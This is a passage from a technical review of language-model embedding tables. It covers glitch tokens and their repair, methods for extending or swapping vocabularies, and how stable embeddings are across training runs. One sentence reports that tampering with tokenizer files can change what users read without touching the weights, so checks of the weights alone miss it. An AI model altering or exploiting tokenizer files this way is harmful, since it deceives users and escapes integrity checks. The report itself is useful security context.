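where h is the last hidden state and pⱼ is the probability the model gave to the token. A token that is never the right answer only gets pushes of this kind, so the rows of all such tokens drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output rows of some entries known to be unused, call the result u_ref, and measure how far each other row points away from it:

distanceᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

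A small distance suggests that the token hardly occurred in training. They use this measure for models with tied tables.

Neither measure proves that a token is a glitch token, so Land and Bartolo prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a glitch token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. For OLMo, whose training text is public, both measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text, from absent tokens to extremely common ones. When they tested all 49,575 entries instead of the top 2%, the number of confirmed tokens rose only from 175 to 191.

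Confirmed glitch tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. GlitchHunter, another detection method from 2024, looks for dense clusters of embedding rows. Its developers studied 182,517 tokens in seven models, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026).

A token can also have a well-trained input embedding and still be nearly impossible for the model to output. Jamba's start-of-text marker clearly occurred in training, but it appeared only as input and was never a prediction target. The highest output probability Land and Bartolo could get for it was about 10⁻⁸.

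OpenAI's models before GPT-4o responded to many glitch tokens with invented text, and then failed to distinguish their wrong output from the user's input. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of similar failures in newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Splitting the string differently

If a glitch token fails because of its own embedding row, the same string should work better when the model receives it as other tokens. Tang and colleagues tested this without changing any weights. In one of their examples, a model correctly describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into normal tokens. It describes a game about building forts when the prompt instead uses "fortawesome", a single glitch token.

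Their definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. A token qualifies if the model fails any of three tasks, which are repeating the token, spelling it and counting its characters. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 11.9% to 19.5% of the vocabulary in the ten models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Many of the 22,026 probably have well-trained rows, since models often have trouble with the letters of ordinary words. Tokens that fail only the counting task make up 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model.

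Deleting the merge rule that builds a glitch token can fix that token but break normal tokens that are built from it. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but without its merge rule the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure" either. For Llama, deleting these rules fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the total share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

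GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone and replaces IDs after the tokenizer has finished. For each glitch token, it first prepares a replacement:

1. It finds sequences of at most nine normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes.
2. It ranks them by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail on a few simple prompts, and keeps the best eight.
3. It discards any sequence that fails one of three basic tests and scores the rest on 12 further prompts.
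4. It accepts the winner only if the model also passes four prompts that played no part in the choice.

The score in the third step is

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 · N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 · Δ / 8

where N_fix is the number of prompts the replacement fixes, N_reg the number it breaks, m₊ the number the model passed with the original token, and Δ the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passed four of the 12 prompts. A replacement with two extra tokens that fixes six prompts but breaks one gets 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005, which is slightly negative, so GlitchPatch rejects it.

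Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. No normal token got worse when tested alone, because GlitchPatch never replaces one. Choosing a split for each token mattered a great deal, since undoing just the last merge of every glitch token repaired only 38% to 44% of them in three models. GlitchEdit, an earlier method that edits the embedding rows of glitch tokens, repaired 58.4% across the ten models.

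These percentages exaggerate how many rows were at fault. Two of the three tests are spelling and counting, and splitting a token into smaller pieces makes both easier even if its row is fine. Better evidence comes from a separate test on 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models, where accuracy on questions about the things these strings name rose from 43.7% to 69.3%.

The weights were frozen, so the models already stored those answers but couldn't retrieve them through the token's own row. They had presumably learned the facts from other spellings, such as capitalized forms, which the tokenizer splits into well-trained pieces. This fits the EMBER experiments, in which a row seemed to identify the topic while the layers supplied most of the facts. However, 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell.

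### Rows for new tokens

Developers replace or extend a vocabulary mostly to save computation. A tokenizer built mainly from English text splits Thai or Hindi into many small pieces, and the model needs one step for each piece it writes. Training a new model from scratch would fix this but would take an enormous amount of computation. In 2024, Gu and colleagues proposed ReTok, which needs less computation because it replaces the tokenizer of a finished model and then trains only the embedding table.

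Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) at Liquid AI built on this idea in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*. They nearly doubled the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model, from 64,400 entries to 125,017. They kept the old merge rules and had the tokenizer learn more rules from multilingual text, so every new token is an exact sequence of old ones. Thai text then needed a quarter as many tokens.

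Of the old entries, 63,151 kept their strings and their rows in the model's tied embedding tables but got new IDs. The permutation result implies that this renumbering does no harm, so any damage must come from the new tokens.

For a new token t that consists of the old tokens t₁, …, t_N, Smith and colleagues start from the average of the old rows:

e(t) = (e(t₁) + … + e(t_N)) / N

Suppose a new vocabulary has a single token for " quantum mechanics". If the row for " quantum" is (0.9, 0.3) and the row for " mechanics" is (0.3, 0.6), the new row is their average, (0.6, 0.45).

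Averaging limits how probable the new token can be as output. Because scores are inner products, the new token's score is the average of its two pieces' scores. After "Niels Bohr helped to found", " quantum" might score 8 and " mechanics" 2, which gives the combined token a score of 5. An average can't exceed its largest value, so until further training changes the new row, the model can't assign the new token a higher probability than its likeliest piece.

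*AdaptiVocab* (Nakash, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted averages to reduce this problem. The first piece gets the most weight in the output row, because the model has to choose the new token where it would otherwise have chosen " quantum". The last piece gets the most weight in the input row, because the next word has to follow " mechanics". If the favoured piece counts twice as much as the other, the output row is (0.7, 0.4) and the input row is (0.5, 0.5). The combined token then scores 6 instead of 5. Researchers showed in January 2026 that a row rebuilt in another model from the same coefficients can behave differently.

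AdaptiVocab adapts a model to one narrow subject, such as the history of physics. Each new token takes over the ID of an entry that is rare in text about the subject, often a foreign word. The ID gets both a new string and a new row, so the method combines relabelling with a row edit. After brief training of the two tables and two of the layers, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B needed over 25% fewer tokens. Nakash and colleagues report no loss in the quality of generated text or on 900 multiple-choice questions. But the questions come from the same three subjects as the new tokens, and most of the removed entries never occur in text about those subjects, so these results can't show what the models lost on other subjects.

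Changing which string an ID stands for can also be an attack. NVIDIA in 2024 and the security company HiddenLayer in May 2026 showed that altering tokenizer files can change what users read without changing the weights, so a check of the weights alone would miss the attack.

### Accuracy before and after the change

Smith and colleagues measured their model before the change, right after it, after training only the new rows, and after training the whole model. The table shows its average score on eight benchmarks and its accuracy on translated versions of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The second column gives the average number of old tokens that one new token replaces in ordinary text.

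| Test | Old tokens per new token | Before | Right after | New rows trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight benchmarks | – | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| German | 1.03 | 56.1 | 53.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| Chinese | 1.09 | 53.9 | 46.5 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Korean | 1.19 | 50.7 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| Arabic | 1.40 | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Hindi | 2.38 | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
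| Vietnamese | 2.59 | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |

Among the four languages that the old tokenizer already handled well, accuracy fell by 2.6 points in German, where text contains few new tokens, and by 18.5 points in Arabic, where it contains many. Hindi and Vietnamese started too close to guessing to fall as far as Arabic. This is what one would expect if the copied rows still worked under their new IDs and the averaged rows worked badly. Code fits this explanation less well. Its score fell from 30.9 to 20.8 although code needs almost the same number of tokens as before, perhaps because one wrong token can break a whole program.

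The Arabic score then recovered to 50.1% while the layers and all the copied rows stayed frozen. The layers had kept the ability to answer Arabic questions, and only the new tokens' vectors had to improve. Neologism learning relies on the same principle for a single word. The Arabic recovery took 600 billion tokens of text, though it isn't clear how much less would have been enough.

In another run, Smith and colleagues again kept the layers frozen but trained all the rows at this stage, including the copied ones. They had hoped the old rows would adjust to the new vocabulary.

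| Test | Only new rows trained | All rows trained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 49.4 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of outputs without repetitive loops | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The model could still answer four-option multiple-choice questions as well as before, but it could hardly write code anymore. Smith and colleagues think the copied rows drifted away from what the frozen layers were fitted to. Because the input and output tables are tied, they can't tell which one caused the damage. Suslik and colleagues had trouble with even small changes to the output table, which suggests the damage came from the output.

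The same symptoms appeared in a run where the layers could adapt. When the team trained the whole model mainly on English text in the last stage, it scored 27.0 on MATH500, compared with 61.8 after training on a balanced mixture. So a collapse of this kind doesn't by itself show that rows and layers no longer fit together.

### Matching tokens by co-occurrence

If developers adopt another model's tokenizer instead of extending their own, they can't always count on a neat list of old pieces for each new token. The TokAlign method by Li and colleagues instead looks for an old token that occurs in similar surroundings. It has four steps:

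1. Split the same collection of text with the old and the new tokenizer. The collection is 40% multilingual text, 30% code and 30% mathematics.
2. Count which tokens occur near each other, and use GloVe to turn these counts into a vector of 300 numbers for every token in each vocabulary.
3. Match each new token with the old token whose GloVe vector is most similar. Tokens that are in both vocabularies need no matching.
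4. Copy the matched token's rows from the model's own embedding and output tables.

GloVe vectors are used only to find the match and never enter the model. The match doesn't have to make sense to a person. Li and colleagues looked at nine new tokens from three languages and found that most had no clear relationship in meaning to their closest matches. They point out that many tokens are word fragments, which have little meaning of their own.

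Copying the matched rows helps, but the model still performs poorly. The table shows Pythia 1B's perplexity (lower is better) after it received Qwen2's vocabulary.

| Text | Before | Right after | After 2,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 languages | 8.2 | about 120 | 6.9 |
| English | 21.7 | about 100 | 23.6 |

The average ended up better than before the change, but this doesn't mean that the new vocabulary improved what Pythia had learned, because the 2,000 steps used multilingual text and Pythia had learned mainly from English. Its performance in English didn't quite return to its earlier level.

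The choice of starting rows still matters after 5,000 steps of training, or about 10 billion tokens. In the tests with Gemma's vocabulary, Pythia 1B reached 48.4% with matched rows, 42.8% when every new token started from the average of the whole old table, and about 35.6% with random rows.

Li and colleagues also shuffled part of the matching at random. Shuffling a larger share raised the initial error and slowed the recovery. This is a gradual version of a row shuffle, and it suggests that the damage grows with the number of misplaced rows.

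TokAlign++, a follow-up by Li and colleagues, treats the two vocabularies as if they were two languages and uses a method from machine translation to match their token vectors more accurately. With this better match, Pythia 1B reached 48.8% after 1,000 training steps, four fifths fewer than before.

### What nobody held constant

Many glitch tokens are usernames, fragments of code or spelling mistakes such as "useRalative", so a model may do badly on them partly because it knows little about what they refer to. GlitchPatch avoids this problem by comparing two splits of the same string, but most observations of glitch tokens don't. A controlled experiment would train a model on text in which the tokenizer always splits certain common words, then test it on the single tokens for those words, which it never saw in training. The model would know the words well, so any failure would come from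 the untrained embeddings.

Models that share a vocabulary also differ in more than their training text. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed glitch tokens and Gemma 7B has 800, and it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from size. Developers also treat the embedding rows of unused tokens differently. Weight decay shrinks these rows in OLMo v1.7, but the first version of OLMo had no weight decay, and GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply it only to rows that are in use. Row lengths therefore can't be compared across models to measure how much training a token got.

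When developers replace a vocabulary, they change how text is split, the embedding rows and the amount of training all at once. Smith and colleagues' final model scored 3.6 points higher than the original, but it had also trained on another 400 billion tokens with no weights frozen. They acknowledge that the extra training may explain the gain. To separate the effect of the new vocabulary from that of the extra training, they would have had to train the original model on the same text with its old tokenizer.

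Average scores can also miss changes in particular associations. Smith and colleagues' model had the same MMLU score in both runs of the first stage, although in one it had nearly lost the ability to write working code. A model with a new vocabulary could match its old benchmark score and still have weaker links between some words, such as " Paris" and " France", and stronger links between others.

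## How stable embeddings are across training runs

Two models can score about the same and still differ internally, even if nobody has edited their vocabularies. If a developer trains the same model design twice on the same text but changes the seed, the number that determines the random starting values, the two embedding tables will contain numbers that look unrelated. How much the tables agree depends on whether one compares the vectors' coordinates, their relations to each other, or their effects on the model's outputs.

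### Coordinates, relations and effects

Suppose two training runs give three words these embedding rows:

| Word | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Rome | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| banana | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |

The second table is the first one rotated by 90 degrees, which turns every (x, y) into (−y, x). All six coordinates have changed, and each word's new row is at a right angle to its old one.

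The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. Every row here has length √5, so the similarity of Paris and Rome is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 0.8 in the first run and ((−1) × (−2) + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.8 in the second. In both runs, the similarity is 0 for Paris and banana and −0.6 for Rome and banana.

The rotation's effect on outputs depends on whether the rest of the model is rotated to match. Suppose the layers are again the identity and "France" has the output row (2, 1) in the first run. France then scores 5 after Paris, 4 after Rome and 0 after banana. If the second run has the rotated output row (−1, 2), all three scores are the same and the two models behave identically. But if someone puts the second run's embedding table into the first model, France scores 0 after Paris and 5 after banana, even though the cosines between embeddings are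 unchanged.

Outputs can also stay the same while the cosines change. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding row in the first run and halve the first coordinate of France's output row, the three scores stay at 5, 4 and 0, but the cosine between Paris and Rome rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

Real runs don't have to differ by an exact rotation, but there are reasons to expect something similar. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a trained table of word vectors as

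W = U√Σ R

where U depends on which words occur in which contexts. If R is a rotation, it cancels out of every inner product, because WWᵀ = UΣUᵀ. Two runs on the same text would then have different coordinates and the same cosines. *Probability Signature* (2025) found a matching pattern in trained models. Tokens such as "/a", "/b" and "/c", which tend to have the same tokens after them, had very similar vectors. The exception was "/e", which never occurred in the training text.

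The training text doesn't fully determine the embeddings, though. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small models from very small starting values. The embedding rows first reflected which answers each token tends to go with, and only later how those answers depend on the other tokens. In an addition task, the rows for numbers first formed a line and later also separated into odd and even. Earlier studies that Yao and colleagues cite found that the size of the starting values also affects how the rows end up arranged. So two embedding tables trained on the same text may differ because their starting values differed in size, or because one is at an earlier stage of training.

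### Overlap between nearest neighbours

A simple way to compare relations is to look at each word's nearest neighbours. Let N_A(w) be the ten words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of word w in run A, and N_B(w) the same for run B. The stability of w is the share of neighbours that the two runs have in common:

stability(w) = |N_A(w) ∩ N_B(w)| / 10

Rotating a whole table doesn't affect this measure, since it leaves every cosine alone.

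Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, measured the stability of static word vectors by counting how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two training runs share. They trained word2vec three times on arts articles from the *New York Times*, with different random starts. For the word "international", the first and second runs shared four neighbours ("metropolitan", "national", "society" and "rhode"), the first and third shared three, and the second and third shared five, for an average of 40%. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists.

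The team then tried to predict the stability of 2,521 words from properties of the word, the training text and the algorithm. The pairs of tables they compared could differ in any of these, as well as in the random start. Several factors mattered:

- Numerals were the most stable words, with an average overlap of 47%. Nouns averaged 30% and punctuation marks 22%.
- Tables trained on the same kind of text agreed more than tables trained on different kinds.
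- GloVe produced more stable vectors than word2vec.
- Words that first appeared late in the training text were less stable.

The last factor had the largest weight in the team's regression, but leaving it out reduced the share of variation explained only slightly, from 30.1% to 29.1%. About 70% of the variation was unexplained with or without it.

Frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in stability. In a separate test on a smaller text collection, rare words were less stable than common ones, while words of medium frequency varied greatly in stability. The regression may understate the role of frequency because it covered only words found in all seven text collections, which probably excluded most rare words.

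In a later study, *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020), Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea examined Wikipedia text in 40 languages and Bible translations in 97. For English, they also trained GloVe on different samples of Wikipedia. The word "rock" had a stability of 66.7% across three samples. Most of its neighbours were about music, but two of the neighbour lists included "climbing" and one included "sedimentary", so part of the variation came from how prominent the word's other meanings were in each sample.

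Average stability was far lower, ranging from 0.58% for Korean to 2.46% for Vietnamese with samples of 100,000 sentences. These averages include every word that occurred at least five times, and most words in a sample that small are rare, so the low averages suggest that frequency matters after all. Languages that build words with many prefixes and suffixes tended to have less stable vectors, possibly because a word's occurrences are spread over many forms, each of which is rarer.

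But unstable vectors needn't lead to unstable results. Wendlandt and colleagues used word2vec vectors as the input to a small network that labels parts of speech. The network labelled 85.0% of words correctly when the vectors stayed fixed during its training and 95.5% when training could adjust them. Training tended to move less stable vectors more.

### How rows settle during one run

A language model's embedding rows and layers develop together during training. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, studied this process in 339 versions of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B saved during training. For each version, they computed the distances between the embedding rows of many words and measured how well these matched grammatical categories, human judgments of similarity and the distances in the finished model.

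The embeddings' match with human judgments approached its final level within 10,000 training steps, and their match with grammar and meaning generally peaked about 15% of the way through training. The embeddings kept changing after that, most of all for rare, often technical words, which moved closer to their own inflected forms.

The most frequent words kept no trace of their random starting positions, but rare words kept some, as expected given that the input rows of rare tokens get few updates. Rare tokens should therefore have less stable relations across seeds, because each seed starts them in different positions. Papadimitriou and Prince followed one run of each model, so they didn't test this directly.

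### Agreement between the predictions of different runs

The effect on outputs is easier to compare across runs, because every run assigns probabilities to the same tokens. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the difference between two models' predictions p and q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

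The sum runs over all tokens s that could come next, and the result is 0 if the two predictions are identical. If one run gives France a probability of 0.8 and Italy 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09 with natural logarithms.

The team averaged this over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in text that the models hadn't trained on. They used five seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found four phases:

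| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Tokens by their overall frequency, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Tokens that depend on the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, at least in larger models | Tokens that depend increasingly on earlier text |

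In the third phase, every model's predictions become more accurate while the models become less like each other. They all start using context, but at first in different ways. The fourth phase begins at about the time models develop induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also stabilize training, although the only evidence so far is that the two events coincide.

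Runs of larger models came back into agreement faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged again, and finished training about as far apart as they had started. They may still have learned something in common, because untrained models agree only in treating every token as about equally likely. The largest model in the study has 410 million parameters, so it's unclear how closely two runs of a modern large model would agree.

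Agreement also depended heavily on how frequent the next token in the text was. It stayed fairly high through the third phase for frequent tokens, but for rare ones it fell sharply and ended below its starting level. Predictions of function words, such as "the" and "of", agreed more than predictions of nouns and verbs.

This fits the finding that the embeddings of rare words keep traces of their random initial values, but it doesn't show that those embeddings cause the disagreement. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by the token that came next, not by the tokens the models had read. Rare words may be harder to predict, and two models with identical embedding tables could still disagree about them because their layers differ.

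### Shared geometry between models

Most comparisons of the tables themselves use released models, which differ in more than their seeds. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* compared models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers computed the cosine similarity of every pair among the same 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated these similarities between models. This works even when one model's vectors have more dimensions than another's, because each cosine is a single number.

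Most models in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families had strongly correlated cosines. There were two exceptions:

- The larger Llama 3 models have untied tables, and their output tables matched those of the other models well, but their embedding tables did not.
- The Gemma 2 models had low correlations with one another, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

The Llama result suggests that the shared structure is mainly on the output side. Lopardo and colleagues found that training shapes tied tables more for output than for input, so the high correlations between tied models may be weak evidence of how stable a separate embedding table would be.

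The researchers also compared smaller neighbourhoods by reconstructing each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours. Most tokens had similar weights in different models of a family. For some tokens, the weights had no similarity across models, and the researchers suspect that these are glitch tokens whose embeddings are still mostly random.

These results can't separate the effect of the seed from that of model size or training text. Models in a family probably share much of their training text, which raises agreement, and some start from the same trained weights. For example, an instruction-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, and the cosines of the two correlated almost perfectly. Rare tokens may be an exception, since *To See the Unseen* (2026) found signs in Gemma 3 that their embedding rows collapse towards each other during instruction tuning.

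*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) includes both kinds of comparison, though for attention instead of embeddings. It compares profiles of attention over the tokens of a text, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Pairs of models | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |
| Same family and data, different sizes | 0.89 |
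| Same Pythia model, different seeds | 0.82 |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | 0.76 |

Instruction tuning seems to change the profile less than a new seed does. The researchers measured the Pythia pairs on longer texts than the other pairs, so the 0.82 isn't strictly comparable. A model could also keep its attention profile while its embedding rows change, or the reverse.

### When the analysis has its own seed

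Some methods of comparing tables add random variation of their own. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down each row of an output table into a combination of a few learned directions, called features. For example, a feature that contributes to the rows for "bug", "defect" and "flaw" seems to stand for faults in software or elsewhere. The training that produces these features starts from random values, so repeating it on the same table can give different features.

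To find out how much this matters, the team analysed the same output table from Qwen3.5-2B three times with different seeds, at each of two settings. For pairs of words such as "bug" and "insect", they collected the features that most favoured one word over the other and listed those features' top tokens.

When two analyses agreed on a token, the third also found it 72% to 75% of the time, compared with 43% to 49% for a simpler nearest-neighbour method. The complete lists agreed much less, with an average overlap of 0.21 at one setting and 0.24 at the other. Overlap is the number of tokens found in both lists divided by the number found in either, so two lists of 20 tokens that share seven have an overlap of 0.21.

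So if a researcher analyses the embedding tables of two models this way and gets different groups of tokens, the difference may come from the method rather than the tables. Repeating the analysis on each table would show how much disagreement to expect from the method alone. Cosines and nearest neighbours don't have this problem, because recomputing them on the same table gives the same answer.

The problem may also affect edits such as EMBER's, which rely on directions found in the embedding table. Suslik and colleagues would have to repeat the search with several seeds to show how much an edit depends on the directions one analysis happened to find.

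### Why stability doesn't predict the effect of an edit

Consider a small change Δ to the embedding row for " Paris" in a trained model. The score of " France" changes by approximately

g · Δ

where g is the gradient of that score with respect to the row. It gives the direction in which a change to the row raises the score fastest. The gradient depends on the layers, the output table and the rest of the text. Comparing the cosines of two embedding tables involves none of these. Two runs can therefore agree on every neighbour of " Paris" and still respond differently to a change in its row.

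If an edit adds Δ to the output row for " France" and changes nothing else, the token's score changes by exactly h · Δ, where h is the last hidden state. The same Δ can raise the score in one training run and lower it in another, because the two runs produce different hidden states.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much a vector's effect depends on the output table applied to it. The example uses the hidden state that Pythia-1B computes for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps. With the output table from the same step, the model preferred the incorrect "is", but with the table from the end of training, the same hidden state led to "are". The hidden state already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early output table didn't use it.

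This also explains why people can sometimes swap embedding tables between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, as Bhushan and colleagues did. The tuned model started from the base model's weights, so their coordinates and layers still largely correspond. Two runs from different seeds may have equally similar cosines, but their coordinates don't correspond, so swapping their tables would resemble the rotation that made "banana" lead to France.

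Editing the embedding row of a word that is unstable across runs could do as much damage as editing the row of a stable word. Even if a rare word has different neighbours in every run, each run's layers may have adapted to the row they were trained with.

Shared relations can still help carry a change from one model to another, if someone first works out how their coordinates correspond. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* tested this with steering vectors, which are added to a model's hidden states to make some behaviour, such as refusing requests, more likely. The paper used the output rows of 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map A from one model's space to the other's, then added Av to the second model's hidden states, where v is the first model's steering vector. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 affected the 8B version in much the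 same way as its own did. But the 8B model's output table is one of those that match across the family, and its embedding table isn't, so the result may not extend to edits of embedding rows.

The Pythia models trained with different seeds could be used to test whether words with more stable relations to other words also respond more consistently to the same edit. A researcher could move one city's embedding halfway towards another's in every run and measure how much the probabilities of the two countries change. They could then compare these changes across runs with the neighbour overlap of the two cities.
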